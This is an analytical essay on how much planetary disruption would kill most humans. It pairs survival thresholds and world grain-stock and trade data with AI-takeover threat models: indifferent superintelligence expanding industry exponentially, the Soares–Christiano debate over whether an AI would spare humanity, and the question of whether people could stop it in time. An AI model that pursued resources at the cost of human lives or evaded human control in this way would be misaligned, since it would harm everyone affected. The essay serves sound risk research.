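# How little planetary disruption would suffice to kill most humans

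## What people need from the planet, and how the claim can be tested

People everywhere depend on a few conditions at the Earth's surface: air with enough oxygen, temperatures the body can tolerate, fresh water, and harvests large enough to last until the next. Researchers who study global catastrophes call a change in such a condition a perturbation, and they ask how large a perturbation people could survive. One claim in this field is that if some process began converting the planet to other uses, most people would die early in the conversion, because changes far smaller than the full conversion would ruin the food supply, the water supply and the climate they depend on. The claim comes from arguments about advanced AI running mines, factories and power plants without regard for people. The physical part of it does not depend on who runs the factories, and nearly all the evidence comes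 from agronomy, climate science, the history of famine and disaster research.

### Famine, the death of most people, and extinction

Discussions of the claim often run three outcomes together, although they lie very far apart.

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC 2024), the scale that governments and UN agencies use to grade hunger, classifies an area as in famine when at least one household in five faces an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of children under five suffer acute malnutrition, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation or from malnutrition combined with disease. FEWS NET (2024), an American early-warning network, gives the same thresholds. At two deaths per 10,000 people a day, a population loses about 7% in a year and would need more than nine years to lose half. To lose half within one year, its death rate would have to be nine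 or ten times as high.

"Most people" means more than half of the world's population, or over four billion. Published figures for a "global catastrophe" usually refer to much smaller death tolls. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) collects definitions that include one starting at ten million deaths and another starting at a tenth of humanity.

Extinction means that no humans remain, or too few to continue the species. As ÓhÉigeartaigh points out, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every kind of environment people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Some forecasting studies set the threshold at 5,000 survivors, about one person in 1.7 million. A disaster that killed 99.9% of humanity would leave about eight million people, far above that threshold. Extinction may therefore be unlikely even when there is a strong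 case that most people would die. Likewise, evidence that a disruption would cause famine in many countries is only weak evidence that it would kill most people.

### Air, heat, water and food

Lack of oxygen kills fastest. Normal air is 20.9% oxygen. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's bulletin on industrial accidents, *Hazards of Nitrogen Asphyxiation* (2003), gives 19.5% as the minimum for American workplaces, with impaired thinking and coordination at 16%, and unconsciousness and death below 10%. At 4 to 6%, a person falls into a coma in less than 40 seconds. Below 6%, death follows in five to eight minutes, according to Berkeley Lab's *Oxygen deficiency hazards and asphyxiation*. These percentages apply at sea level. The lungs depend on the partial pressure of oxygen, which is its share of the air multiplied by the total air pressure, so climbers struggle in mountain air even though it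 is still 20.9% oxygen. At sea level, the oxygen share would have to fall by about half before the air killed people outright.

Heat can kill within hours. The danger is usually measured by wet-bulb temperature, which combines heat and humidity and shows whether sweating can still cool the body. Many climate studies take six hours at 35°C wet-bulb as the limit of survival. That limit assumes a person of average size who is resting, unclothed, in the shade and fully used to heat. *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* (Vanos, Guzman-Echavarria and colleagues, 2023) replaced it with a model of heat flow through the bodies of younger and older women, and counted anyone whose core temperature reached 43°C as dead. In very humid air, the model's limits were about a degree below the old one. In dry air the gap was much wider, because the body cannot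 produce sweat fast enough. At 25% relative humidity, the model's limit for surviving six hours in the shade was an air temperature of 49.9°C (31.3°C wet-bulb) for a young woman and 45.4°C (27.8°C wet-bulb) for a woman over 65.

A person can be in danger well before that. Marino (2026), in *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance*, cites chamber tests in which the body begins to lose control of its temperature near 30 to 31°C wet-bulb during light activity. He rejects any single threshold because local shade, wind and access to water determine who overheats, and he considers the global average temperature a poor guide to that risk. None of the lethal heatwaves catalogued in *Reclassifying lethal heat* (2026) exceeded 35°C wet-bulb, and 56.5% of them stayed below 25°C. So moderate heat kills some people, many of them already ill or old. To kill most people directly, heat would have to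 exceed the physiological limits for hours at a time where most people live, and leave them nowhere cooler to go.

People can survive only days without water. A resting person in mild conditions loses about 1.5 litres a day, in roughly equal parts through the skin, breath and urine. The body produces up to half a litre a day by burning food, so *The physiology of survival* (Tipton and Montgomery, 2025) gives a minimum of about one litre to drink. Someone walking around in hot weather needs four litres or more. With nothing to drink, a person in a hot climate can die in as little as three days. Hunger strikers who refuse both food and fluids die within about a week, according to *Providing health care in politically charged contexts*, a study of a hunger strike by asylum seekers in Germany. Even at four litres each, humanity would drink only about 12 cubic kilometres a year, far less than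 farms use. For most people, irrigation, pumps or treatment works would probably fail long before the planet ran short of drinking water.

People can go without food longer than without their other physical needs, and its thresholds need the most care. Tipton and Montgomery put average energy use at about 2,400 kcal a day with normal activity and 1,400 kcal at rest. The UN's World Food Programme uses 2,100 kcal as its benchmark. Modellers of famine after nuclear war set the survival ration at 1,911 kcal, the average intake of a population that is underweight but still does its ordinary work. This figure looks low partly because it includes children. Around 1,145 kcal covers only what the average person's body burns at complete rest. Below that, people lose weight quickly even without activity, and then die. The choice of threshold changes any calculated death toll, because a harvest that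 supports 100 people at 1,911 kcal supports 91 at 2,100 kcal and 80 at 2,400 kcal.

A person who drinks but eats nothing usually dies within 40 to 60 days, according to Tipton and Montgomery. Ten prisoners who starved themselves to death in Northern Ireland in 1981 survived for between 46 and 73 days, according to an editor's note in Scientific American's *How Long Can a Person Survive without Food?* The German hunger-strike study gives an average of two to three months for someone of normal weight. In a famine, people more often eat too little for months. They lose muscle and immune defences, and commonly die of an infection, organ failure or cardiac arrest. Children and the elderly are at greatest risk.

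### From perturbation to death in four steps

Bad air and extreme heat act on the body directly, while hunger results from a series of events. The physical environment changes, farms and fisheries produce less, stored food runs out or distribution fails, and people starve or fall ill.

Climate scientists measure soot in the upper atmosphere in teragrams (Tg), or millions of tonnes. Spread evenly around the globe, one teragram comes to about two milligrams above every square metre. They measure flows of energy in watts per square metre (W/m²). The Earth absorbs about 240 W/m² of sunlight, averaged over day and night and over its whole surface. Radiative forcing is the change that a gas or particle makes to the balance between that sunlight and the heat escaping to space. A doubling of carbon dioxide has a forcing of about 4 W/m², and the UN's climate panel puts the likely warming from it at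 2.5 to 4°C, as ÓhÉigeartaigh reports. Modellers also use W/m² for the sunlight lost at ground level. This loss can be much larger than the energy lost by the planet as a whole, because soot absorbs sunlight high in the atmosphere.

The second step uses yield, the harvest per unit of land, usually measured in tonnes per hectare. A tonne of grain holds roughly 3.5 million kcal, and a person on 1,911 kcal a day eats about 700,000 kcal a year. If none of the grain spoils or goes to animals, a tonne therefore keeps five people alive for a year, and a hectare yielding four tonnes keeps twenty alive.

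People can intervene at any point between a colder climate and deaths from famine. Farmers can limit the loss of food by switching to hardier crops or planting in warmer regions. When harvests fall, governments can release stocks, import food, ration it, and divert animal feed to people. Even after distribution has failed, relief workers can keep people alive with food, clean water and medical care. This is why CNN's *Famine Fast Facts* describes famine as a "triple failure" of food production, access to food and response.

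Failure at the third step alone can also be enough. In July 2024 the IPC's review committee concluded that famine was under way in the Zamzam camp in North Darfur, Sudan, where more than 15 months of violence had severely obstructed aid. People starved because grain could not reach them, even though the world was not short of it that year.

The remedies, though, require fuel, ports, a working government, and usually an unharmed region that can send help. A local famine leaves most of these intact elsewhere, but a worldwide disruption might not. ÓhÉigeartaigh, drawing on the astronomer Martin Rees, notes that a breakdown of power and food supply chains would quickly make cities uninhabitable. Duration also matters, because stores that carry a country through one failed harvest may be empty by the next. Soot eventually falls out of the atmosphere, but an industrial expansion with no limit set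 to protect people could keep adding to its effects. Much of the disagreement about the claim is over whether people could still use these remedies in the third or fourth year.

### Why the claim needs several kinds of evidence

Nobody can test the claim by disturbing a planet, and no event in recorded history has killed most of humanity. ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that researchers have to work with what limited knowledge they have, and that firm probabilities are hard to assign for three reasons: some events are so rare that there is little evidence about them, others have no precedent, and many scenarios involve several interacting risks.

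Careful calculation does not remove the difficulty. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving its probability on condition that the argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A is the soundness of the argument, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a calculation puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million, but one such calculation in a hundred is seriously flawed, and in those cases the true chance is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then about eleven in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. Calculations with alarming results can be flawed too. A simulation in which billions starve supports a forecast of billions of deaths only to the extent that its assumptions about soot, crops and human behaviour hold.

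The best protection against error is to use methods that go wrong in different ways. Vanos and colleagues describe the trade-off between two such methods in research on heat. Researchers who match death records to the weather observe actual deaths in whole populations, but they have to extrapolate to temperatures beyond those in the records. Physiologists can isolate the effect of humidity in a climate chamber, though the conditions are idealised and the experiments don't measure deaths.

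The evidence on food is also patchy. Theory can establish whether the claim follows from its premises and how a large perturbation might arise, but not how many degrees or tonnes it would take before people start to die. Crop experiments are the most reliable guide to that, since an agronomist can change the temperature or the light while keeping everything else the same, but each result covers only one crop on one plot. Food accounts, the national tallies of grain grown, stored, traded and eaten, show the size of the margin in an ordinary year, but not how people would respond to a much worse one. Historical cases include how people responded, but the shocks were milder than the claim requires, and the victims could often turn to places that were undamaged.

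Only computer simulations can follow the whole world through years of altered climate, and modellers have to fill many gaps with assumptions. One of the most consequential is the no-trade assumption, under which every country must live on the food it produces. Simulations that include it generally give higher death tolls than those that let grain move to where it is needed.

That leaves expert judgement. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes formal methods for eliciting and combining experts' probability estimates, and recommends them for fields where historical and experimental data are limited. Experts can consider all four steps together, including the ones nobody has managed to model, and they can be asked about extinction as well as famine. But they have often read the same simulations and histories, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had formed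 their estimates independently.

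## The theoretical argument that side effects kill people early in an industrial expansion

AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* gives a short version of the AI argument behind the claim. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, could take control of the world and then expand its industry exponentially. People in remote places might survive the takeover, but they would still have to live with the side effects of that expansion. Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

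1. Industry run by AI systems grows exponentially, without human workers.
2. Nothing in the systems' goals protects the conditions people live in.
3. People can survive only within a narrow band of those conditions.
4. Nobody stops or redirects the expansion in time.
5. Therefore most people die while most of the planet is still unconverted.

The argument assumes that nobody stops the expansion, though writers often leave this premise out. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) includes it in the definition of "prepotent" AI. An AI technology is prepotent if it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and if no group of people could stop or reverse the change even if they all agreed to try.

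A planet fully converted to other uses has no farmland, so people who depended on farmland would die before the conversion finished. That much is nearly a truism, but the claim that they would die early in the expansion needs evidence.

### Farmland for machines

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) makes the argument through a story headed "unintentional omnicide", which it presents as still avoidable. In the story, companies hand their correspondence to language models and then buy humanoid robots, which become common from 2027. Some countries grant robots legal rights. In 2030 robots join the workforce as legal persons and soon outcompete people at almost every paid task. They become the main producers and consumers of goods, and eventually most of the electorate.

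In more and more regions, land then becomes more profitable for solar panels and other machine infrastructure than for crops. Food supplies shrink, and fewer and fewer people can afford to eat. In some places, pollution rises to levels that are toxic to people but harmless to machines. People protest, but they have no economic or political power, and robots greatly outnumber them. Within a few years after farming is abandoned worldwide, most of the people still alive die of starvation or other side effects of the machine economy.

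The physical change in this scenario is small relative to the number of people it kills. Cropland covers only about a tenth of the world's land, so machines could take over every field and leave the other nine-tenths unchanged. The climate need not change, and no AI has to seize power. If the richest buyers in an ordinary land market don't need food, they can outbid farmers for the cropland.

However, the story does not fully explain the economics. As harvests shrank, food prices would rise, and farming would become more profitable as long as people could still pay for food. People would therefore have to lose nearly all their income and property before farmland disappeared, and governments would have to let it happen. Not all the deaths in the story are side effects, either, since machines kill violent protesters "as pests".

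### How early is early?

If industry doubles its use of some resource at regular intervals, going from using a fraction *f* of it to using all of it takes log₂(1/*f*) doublings. That is 4.3 doublings starting from 5% and 6.6 starting from 1%.

| Share in use when people die | Doublings left | Years left if use doubles every year | Every two years | Every ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.3 | 4.3 | 8.6 | 43 |
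| 1% | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13 | 66 |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 10 | 20 | 100 |

Suppose most people die when industry uses 1% of the resource. That is early in scale, because 99% is still unused, but how early it is in time depends on the doubling time. If the doubling time is one year, the deaths come less than seven years before industry uses the last of the resource, and if it is ten years, they come 66 years before.

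Starvation also takes time, and industry keeps growing while it happens. If industry ruins the harvests when it reaches 1%, and people live for two more years on stored food, a one-year doubling time brings industry to 4% by the time they die. A ten-year doubling time brings it only to 1.15%. If a group survived for five years with the one-year doubling time, industry would reach 32%.

The table assumes steady doubling until nothing is left, but growth would probably slow as the resource ran short. On a logistic curve, the S-shaped path of growth towards a fixed limit, going from 5% to 95% takes 8.5 of the initial doubling times. That would roughly double the gap for people who died at 5%.

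### How fast machines could multiply

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimated the doubling time for an economy in which machines do all the work. He started from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, and added data on the equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out. From these he calculated the von Neumann growth rate, which is the fastest an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it produces.

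Binder estimated that output would double in 1.1 years if labour were free and factories ran as they do today. The doubling time rose to 1.2 years when he added the cost of robots and computers, more expensive mining and energy, and construction delays, and assumed that factories ran around the clock with normal downtime. It rose to about 2.2 years if people consumed part of the output. None of these figures includes any new technology beyond what it takes to replace human workers. *The industrial explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) also concluded that automated factories could copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology, but Davidson commented on Binder's project, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

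These rates apply to an economy that already consists mainly of mines, construction and machine-building. Today's economy would need several years to shift to that mix. In Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), a less technical account, electricity generation takes about four years to double for the first time and two more to double again.

The main economic case for slower growth comes from Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They treat production as a set of tasks that all depend on one another. In its simplest form, total output is

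Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ < 1

where Yᵢ is the output of task *i* and σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below one, even infinite output of every task but one leaves total output equal to the output of the remaining task. People improve slowly, so any task that still needs them holds back the rest. When Jones and Tonetti assumed that automation would continue as it has in American business since 1950, growth reached only 2.5% a year by 2075. At that rate the economy doubles every 28 years, and going from 1% of a resource to all of it takes about 186 years.

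They also ran the model as if the whole economy automated as fast as the computer industry has. Growth then exploded around 2060, but only once machines had taken over the last remaining tasks. Binder assumes that machines have already done so, and he accepts that forecasts of slow growth may be right if full automation never happens. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about whether and when machines will be able to do every task. An industrial expansion that serves no human customers would need machines to do fewer tasks. Binder points out that it could grow at full speed without automating doctors, lawyers or babysitters.

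Binder also addresses the case where some tasks resist automation. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and output could grow twentyfold, or another 4.3 doublings, before labour ran short. A stall would save people only if growth stopped before industry reached the level that kills them, and an economy twenty times the size of today's might already be above that level.

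### How narrow the band is

Critch and Krueger defend the narrow band with what they call the Human Fragility Argument. Machines can already work under the ocean, in space and on Mars, while people need particular ranges of oxygen, temperature, air pressure and radiation, as well as water and complex food. Earth could become unsurvivable in many ways, even if each is unlikely. If, hypothetically, ten conditions each had an independent 10% chance of leaving the survivable range, there would be a 65% chance that at least one did. Waste heat, orbital solar collectors and self-replicating machines could each push some condition out of range.

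The argument is that a planet remade by AI without regard for safety would be like a planet generated at random, which would almost certainly kill an unprotected person. This comparison is weaker for the early years of an expansion, because industry would start from the Earth as it is, with equipment that people designed to work here, and conditions would drift away from today's values. If the drift continues for long enough, conditions may well end up outside the survivable range, but that is no reason to expect this to happen early. The survivable range is also much wider for some needs than for others. For example, a farm can fail while the air is still breathable.

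Critch and Krueger are arguing about extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that a case for extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and survival would all fail. It is easier to argue that most people would die, because most people depend on farms and supply chains that a few remote communities could do without.

### Indifference, and the price of sparing people

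Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, used a mathematical model to study whether an AI with no interest in people would leave them alone. The agent in their model acts in a universe divided into regions, and its utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the final state of each region. It is indifferent to the region where people live if it assigns the same value to every possible final state of that region. The agent can spend resources in a region and gain resources from it. A "cheap lunch" is a plan that gives back all the resources it uses and produces some new ones, as solar panels eventually generate more energy than it took to make them.

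Adding a cheap lunch in the human region never lowers the agent's total utility, and raises it if the agent can use the extra resources elsewhere. An agent indifferent to what happens in the region therefore has a reason to exploit it and none to leave it alone. The side-effect argument makes a weaker assumption, because pollution harms people even if the agent doesn't want the land they live on.

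Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that showing an action would be useful to an agent doesn't show that the agent would take it. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. Anyone predicting catastrophe has to show that AI systems would pursue power even at the cost of permanently disempowering humanity, and he finds that the usual arguments don't show this. He also asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up a cure for cancer. It refused on moral grounds, but this is weak evidence about what a much more capable system would do with real factories.

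He mainly criticizes the idea of a deliberate pursuit of power, which the farmland story doesn't require. But his point about multiple goals still matters here. A system that gave some weight to human life might give up a little of what it otherwise wanted to protect people, so it matters how much it would have to give up.

In April 2023, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares gave several reasons in *But why would the AI kill us?* why a truly indifferent AI would destroy life on Earth: living things contain usable energy, collectors around the Sun would leave the Earth to freeze, and people might build a rival AI. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied in a comment the same month that climate damage from rapid industrialisation was both more important and more plausible than the blocking of the Sun. He wrote that an AI that developed as fast as possible would "wreck the human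 habitat and incidentally kill a lot of people".

The two agreed that a totally indifferent AI would be deadly, but Christiano doubted that an AI would be totally indifferent. He guessed that keeping the Earth livable would delay the expansion by something like a month rather than a year, and that killing people would increase the AI's resources by only a trillionth to a billionth. Even a very weak preference for human survival would outweigh that gain. He thought such a preference quite likely, since human societies willingly devote more than a trillionth of their resources to many causes.

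Soares answered that his post was only about an AI that didn't care at all. He thought making an AI care slightly was almost as hard as solving the whole problem of giving it the right goals. He had also argued that killing people would be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent a rival AI. Another participant replied that several AI guards for every person would use little energy, even compared with what keeps a human body alive.

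Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, accepts that an AI would give up very little by sparing the Earth, but argues that this does not make humans safer. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be about $77, and Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who wants it. In the podcast interview *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, he conceded that an AI would need to care about people only a tiny amount to spare them, but maintained, like Soares, that building in a tiny amount of concern is as hard as building in full concern.

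The comparison with Arnault shows that an AI wouldn't have a reason to spare humans merely because doing so would take few of its resources. It gives no evidence that the AI would lack other reasons, and both sides rely on intuitions about minds that nobody has built. Christiano's estimate of a month is also a guess, though Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) contains a similar one of probably less than a month and very likely less than a year.

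The same notes list cases in which a weak preference would not be enough. The AI might be impatient, make a mistake or never get round to such a minor priority, or several AIs might be racing one another. Delay matters much more in a race. With a one-year doubling time, an AI that pauses for a month is about 6% smaller than a rival that does not, and one that pauses for a year is half the size. A single AI with no rivals and a very long future could ignore either delay.

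Redwood Research observes that an AI could keep people alive in a shelter while it boiled the oceans. If its only preference about humans were that humanity continue, a few thousand people in a shelter might satisfy it. That would prevent extinction but still allow nearly everyone to die.

### Whether people could stop it in time

Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as an example of people acting quickly on a global danger. It came 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. In that time, an industry that doubles every ten years grows 2.6-fold, while one that doubles every year grows more than 16,000-fold.

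Exponential growth also leaves little time to act on a warning. If people recognise the danger when industry has reached a quarter of the size that would kill them, they have two doublings in which to stop it. That might be twenty years if industry doubles every decade, or two years if it doubles annually. If pollution grows in step with industry and persists, about half of all pollution to date will always have come from the latest doubling, so past experience is a poor guide to what comes next.

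Binder expects regulation to slow an automated economy but doubts that it could prevent one. A country that banned the robots would fall behind as its neighbours grew rich, and even an agreement between the United States and China would have to be enforced in every other country. Governments that no longer needed their citizens as taxpayers or soldiers could also more easily ignore them. These reasons suggest that resistance would be difficult, but they are much too weak to support the assumption that nobody could stop the expansion even if everyone agreed to. During the slow first doublings, while automated factories still need human suppliers, builders and power companies, a government can shut them down far more easily than it could five doublings later.

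### An order of events without thresholds

If all the premises hold, food and habitat fail before the conversion is complete. But the argument does not establish whether most people die when industry uses 5% of the planet's resources, 1% or some other share, because the size of an economy does not determine the damage it does. Binder found no shortage of coal to limit growth, but judged that burning it on such a scale would be catastrophic for the climate. An economy that ran on solar panels and batteries would still double in about a year and a half, or in slightly less time with nuclear power. Industry could therefore grow twentyfold with very different effects on people, depending on its fuel, its pollution and how much farmland it took. Estimating the deaths from any of these effects requires knowing how much food the world can lose before people starve.

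## What food accounts show about grain stocks and trade

Grain is the best place to start because it keeps for years, governments count it, and people could eat most of what now goes to animals and fuel. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) keeps the world's food accounts. On 4 December 2026, it forecast a harvest of 3,000 million tonnes for the year, 1.7% less than in 2025, and use of 2,974 million tonnes in the 2026/27 season. *ФАО вновь повысила прогноз запасов зерновых на конец сезона* (2026), a report by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, says that FAO also forecast that day that stocks would be 979.9 million tonnes at the end of the season, 20 million more than at the start.

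The usual measure of this reserve is the stocks-to-use ratio, the grain left at the end of a season divided by the grain used in a year. FAO (2026) put it at 32.4% in November, and December's larger stock forecast raises it to about 32.6%, calculated the same way.

### How long the grain would last

The world normally uses about 8.1 million tonnes of grain a day, so a stock of 980 million tonnes would last 120 days at that rate if every harvest stopped.

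Grain stocks would last longer if people ate the grain themselves and gave none to animals or fuel plants. The survival ration of 1,911 kcal a day is about 0.55 kg of grain. For 8.3 billion people that is 4.6 million tonnes a day, so the stocks would last about 215 days, or seven months.

Most disasters would reduce harvests rather than end them. The table shows how long stocks would last after harvest losses of different sizes, assuming the remaining harvest came in evenly through the year.

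| Loss of the world grain harvest | Stocks last, at normal use | Stocks last, if people alone eat grain at the survival ration |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 years | No shortfall |
| 25% | 16 months | No shortfall |
| 50% | 8 months | About 6 years |
| 75% | 5 months | 13 months |
| 100% | 4 months | 7 months |

With strict rationing, the harvest could fall by 44% and still feed everyone without drawing on stocks. If it fell by 72%, a year's grain could keep only half of humanity alive.

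Both thresholds leave out potatoes, cassava, soya, sugar, meat and fish, and would be higher if those supplies survived. But farmers have to keep some grain for seed, some of it spoils, and nobody could ration the whole world from the first day, all of which would lower the thresholds. Each month of normal use before rationing began would leave about 24 fewer days of survival rations. Most importantly, the calculations assume that all of humanity shares a single store.

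### Who holds the grain and who uses it

China holds nearly half of the world's reserve of wheat, maize and rice, though it has only about a sixth of the world's people. AMIS, a market information system run by ten international organisations, publishes FAO's estimates of these stocks with and without China. The difference between the two in the September 2026 figures from AMIS's *Market Monitor* (2026) puts China's stocks at about 419 million tonnes, or 48% of the world's 881 million.

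China's stocks would cover about 260 days of its normal use, while those of all other countries would cover only 81 days of theirs. At the survival ration, China could last about eighteen months and the rest of the world about four. The world average of seven months therefore applies only if China shares its reserves with everyone else.

The stock figures are estimates, and the main agencies disagree about them. For wheat at the end of the 2026/27 season, AMIS lists estimates of 350 million tonnes from FAO and 275 million from both the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) and the International Grains Council. For the three grains combined, the USDA total is 15% below FAO's. Stocks outside China would cover 63 days of normal use by the USDA figures, compared with 81 days by FAO's.

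Forecasts also change within a season. In September, FAO expected closing stocks of 947.2 million tonnes, according to Rural Voice's *FAO Cuts 2026 Global Cereal Output Forecast by 3.4 MT*. The December forecast is 33 million tonnes higher, or about four days of normal use. Agencies disagree with each other by much more than that, but neither difference would change the estimate of how long stocks would last by more than a few weeks.

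Animal feed accounts for much of the gap between normal use and the survival ration. FAO's *Food Outlook* put total use of coarse grains (mainly maize, barley and sorghum) at 1,574 million tonnes in 2025/26. Animals ate 927 million tonnes and people ate 234 million. The remaining 414 million went to other uses, such as ethanol, starch and seed.

*Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) describes livestock as a buffer because people could eat the large stores of grain kept for feed in a crisis, although raising animals on grain wastes energy. Cattle and sheep can also live on grass and straw, which people cannot digest.

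Governments would have to intervene quickly to use this buffer. Grain belongs to farmers, traders and feed companies, who sell to whoever pays most, so people who can still afford meat may outbid poorer people who need the grain for bread. Killing the herds early would save the most grain, but farmers would be reluctant while they still hoped for a better harvest.

### A small group of exporters

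The FAO forecasts world grain trade of 503.7 million tonnes in 2026/27, or 17% of the grain the world uses, according to ПРАЙМ. That is enough to keep about 2.5 billion people alive on the survival ration.

If the grain trade stopped but harvests were normal and every importing country rationed what it had left, no more than about 2.5 billion people, or 30% of humanity, would lack a survival ration. The true number would be lower, because many importers could make up part of the loss by feeding less grain to animals. A halt in trade could kill most people only if it also cut off the fuel and fertilizer that harvests depend on, or if it coincided with a harvest failure.

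But a ceiling of 2.5 billion would still allow the worst famine in history, and importers depend on very few sellers to avoid it. USDA (2026) lists the top wheat exporters as the United States, the European Union, Russia, Canada, Australia, Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Argentina. FAO's list of major coarse grain exporters consists of seven of these and Brazil. In 2025/26, the exporters on FAO's list held coarse grain stocks equal to 12.9% of what they used and exported in a year, or about 47 days' worth, compared with a world ratio of 23.6%.

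Exporters can also stop selling when they have plenty. In October 2007 India restricted exports of ordinary rice to hold down prices at home. Vietnam, Egypt and Cambodia followed with their own restrictions over the next several months, and importers such as the Philippines rushed to buy what was left. The world price of rice roughly tripled by the spring of 2008, although the world had just grown a record crop. Each restriction raised the price abroad, which gave the next government a stronger reason to keep its own rice at home.

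Export bans can outlast the emergency that prompted them. India banned wheat exports in 2022. In April 2026, USDA reported that the ban was still in force, except for limited quantities, even though the world wheat market was oversupplied.

War can also block exports. *UN Sees Global Wheat Trade Falling as Black Sea Shipments Slump* (Good, 2026) reported that shipments from Ukraine's Odesa ports and Russia's ports on the Black Sea and the Sea of Azov fell below 500,000 tonnes in September 2026, from 7.8 million a year earlier. As a result, wheat has piled up where farmers grew it. Ukraine's stocks are on course to rise 151% in a year, to 13.1 million tonnes, according to AMIS figures cited in *Global Wheat Stocks Head for a Record* (Good, 2026).

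FAO (2026) attributes the forecast year-on-year rise in global stocks largely to wheat that Russia and Ukraine cannot ship. Ukraine's share alone would keep 65 million people alive for a year on the survival ration. This wheat counts towards the world's 120-day reserve even if it cannot be shipped, so a rising stock figure may be a sign that distribution is failing.

### Trade after a global catastrophe

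The bans of 2007 and the blocked ports of 2026 disrupted trade while world harvests were good. Jehn and colleagues modelled how trade would change if harvests collapsed. They built a network from FAO's 2022 records of trade in wheat, maize, rice and soya beans, which together supply about 60% of the calories people eat. Each country is a node, and each link is the tonnage one country sells to another. They traced grain that passes through an intermediary back to the country that grew it, and left out the smaller flows.

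The model then assumes that a country's exports fall by the same percentage as its yield. If a country loses 30% of its yield, it sells 30% less to each of its customers. The model also assumes that no country can find a new supplier.

The study covers two scenarios. In the first, infrastructure loss, a global failure of electricity and industry has ended the production of fertilizer, pesticides and fuel, and farmers have used up their stocks. In the second, abrupt sunlight reduction, a war between India and Pakistan with 250 nuclear weapons of 100 kilotons each has put 37 Tg of soot into the upper atmosphere. Crop yields for this scenario are from the third year after the war, when harvests are smallest. The median country loses about the same share of its wheat yield in both scenarios, so differences in the wheat results mostly reflect which countries have the largest losses.

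| Crop | Loss of imports after infrastructure loss | Loss of imports after abrupt sunlight reduction (37 Tg) |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 20–30% in most countries, up to 40–60% in some African and European ones | Very uneven, up to 100% in the United States, Norway and Mongolia |
| Rice | 20–30% in most countries | 30–50% in most countries |
| Maize | Spread evenly around the world | Most or all imports in nearly every northern country |
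| Soya beans | 20–40% in most countries | Similar to wheat, but Southeast Asia and Oceania also lose heavily |

Infrastructure loss harms farms everywhere, because almost every country uses some fertilizer and fuel. It does the most damage to intensive farming, which the big exporters rely on, but importers still get over half of their usual supply in most cases. Soot does the most damage at high northern latitudes, where cold makes wheat almost impossible to grow. The United States, Canada, Russia and Ukraine are all in this region, and when their harvests fail, the countries that buy from them lose nearly all of those imports at once. Australia is then the only major wheat exporter left. India grows more wheat than any other country in this scenario, but mostly for its own people.

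The percentages are a poor guide to who would starve. The United States grows far more wheat than it buys, so in a normal year it could lose all its wheat imports with little effect. Losing its own harvest would be the main danger. Tonnages are more informative for countries that depend on imports. China, Türkiye, Indonesia and Egypt lose the most wheat in both scenarios because they buy heavily from Russia and Central Asia. Türkiye loses about 8 million tonnes a year after the sunlight reduction, enough for survival rations for 40 million people, although Turkish mills normally export much of their wheat as flour.

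Rice holds up better than the other crops because India, the leading exporter, stays fairly warm even under the soot, and its farmers use relatively little fertilizer and fuel. Maize does worst because it tolerates cold poorly.

With 5 Tg of soot, some countries lose half of their maize imports, and at 16 Tg a considerable number lose between 40% and almost all of their imports of each crop. The typical loss is about 60% at 37 Tg, and at 150 Tg most countries import almost nothing. Jehn and colleagues found signs of a tipping point between 37 and 47 Tg, beyond which countries trade mainly within their own regional group. When they combined the 37 Tg scenario with infrastructure loss, many countries lost 70 to 100% of their food imports.

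These results depend heavily on the assumption that exports fall by the same percentage as yields, which probably overstates how much importers would receive. A government facing a 30% loss would be more likely to feed its own people first. If the country normally exported half of its harvest and kept domestic consumption unchanged, its exports would fall by 60%. Under the same conditions, a country that normally exported a fifth of its harvest would have nothing left to export after a 20% loss.

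In other ways the model overstates shortages, because it leaves out how countries could adapt. Exporters could slaughter their livestock and sell the grain they saved, and importers could look for new suppliers, as many did after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The model also has no prices, so it cannot show rich countries outbidding poor ones. It is still more realistic than assuming that trade continues as usual or stops completely, as earlier studies of these catastrophes did.

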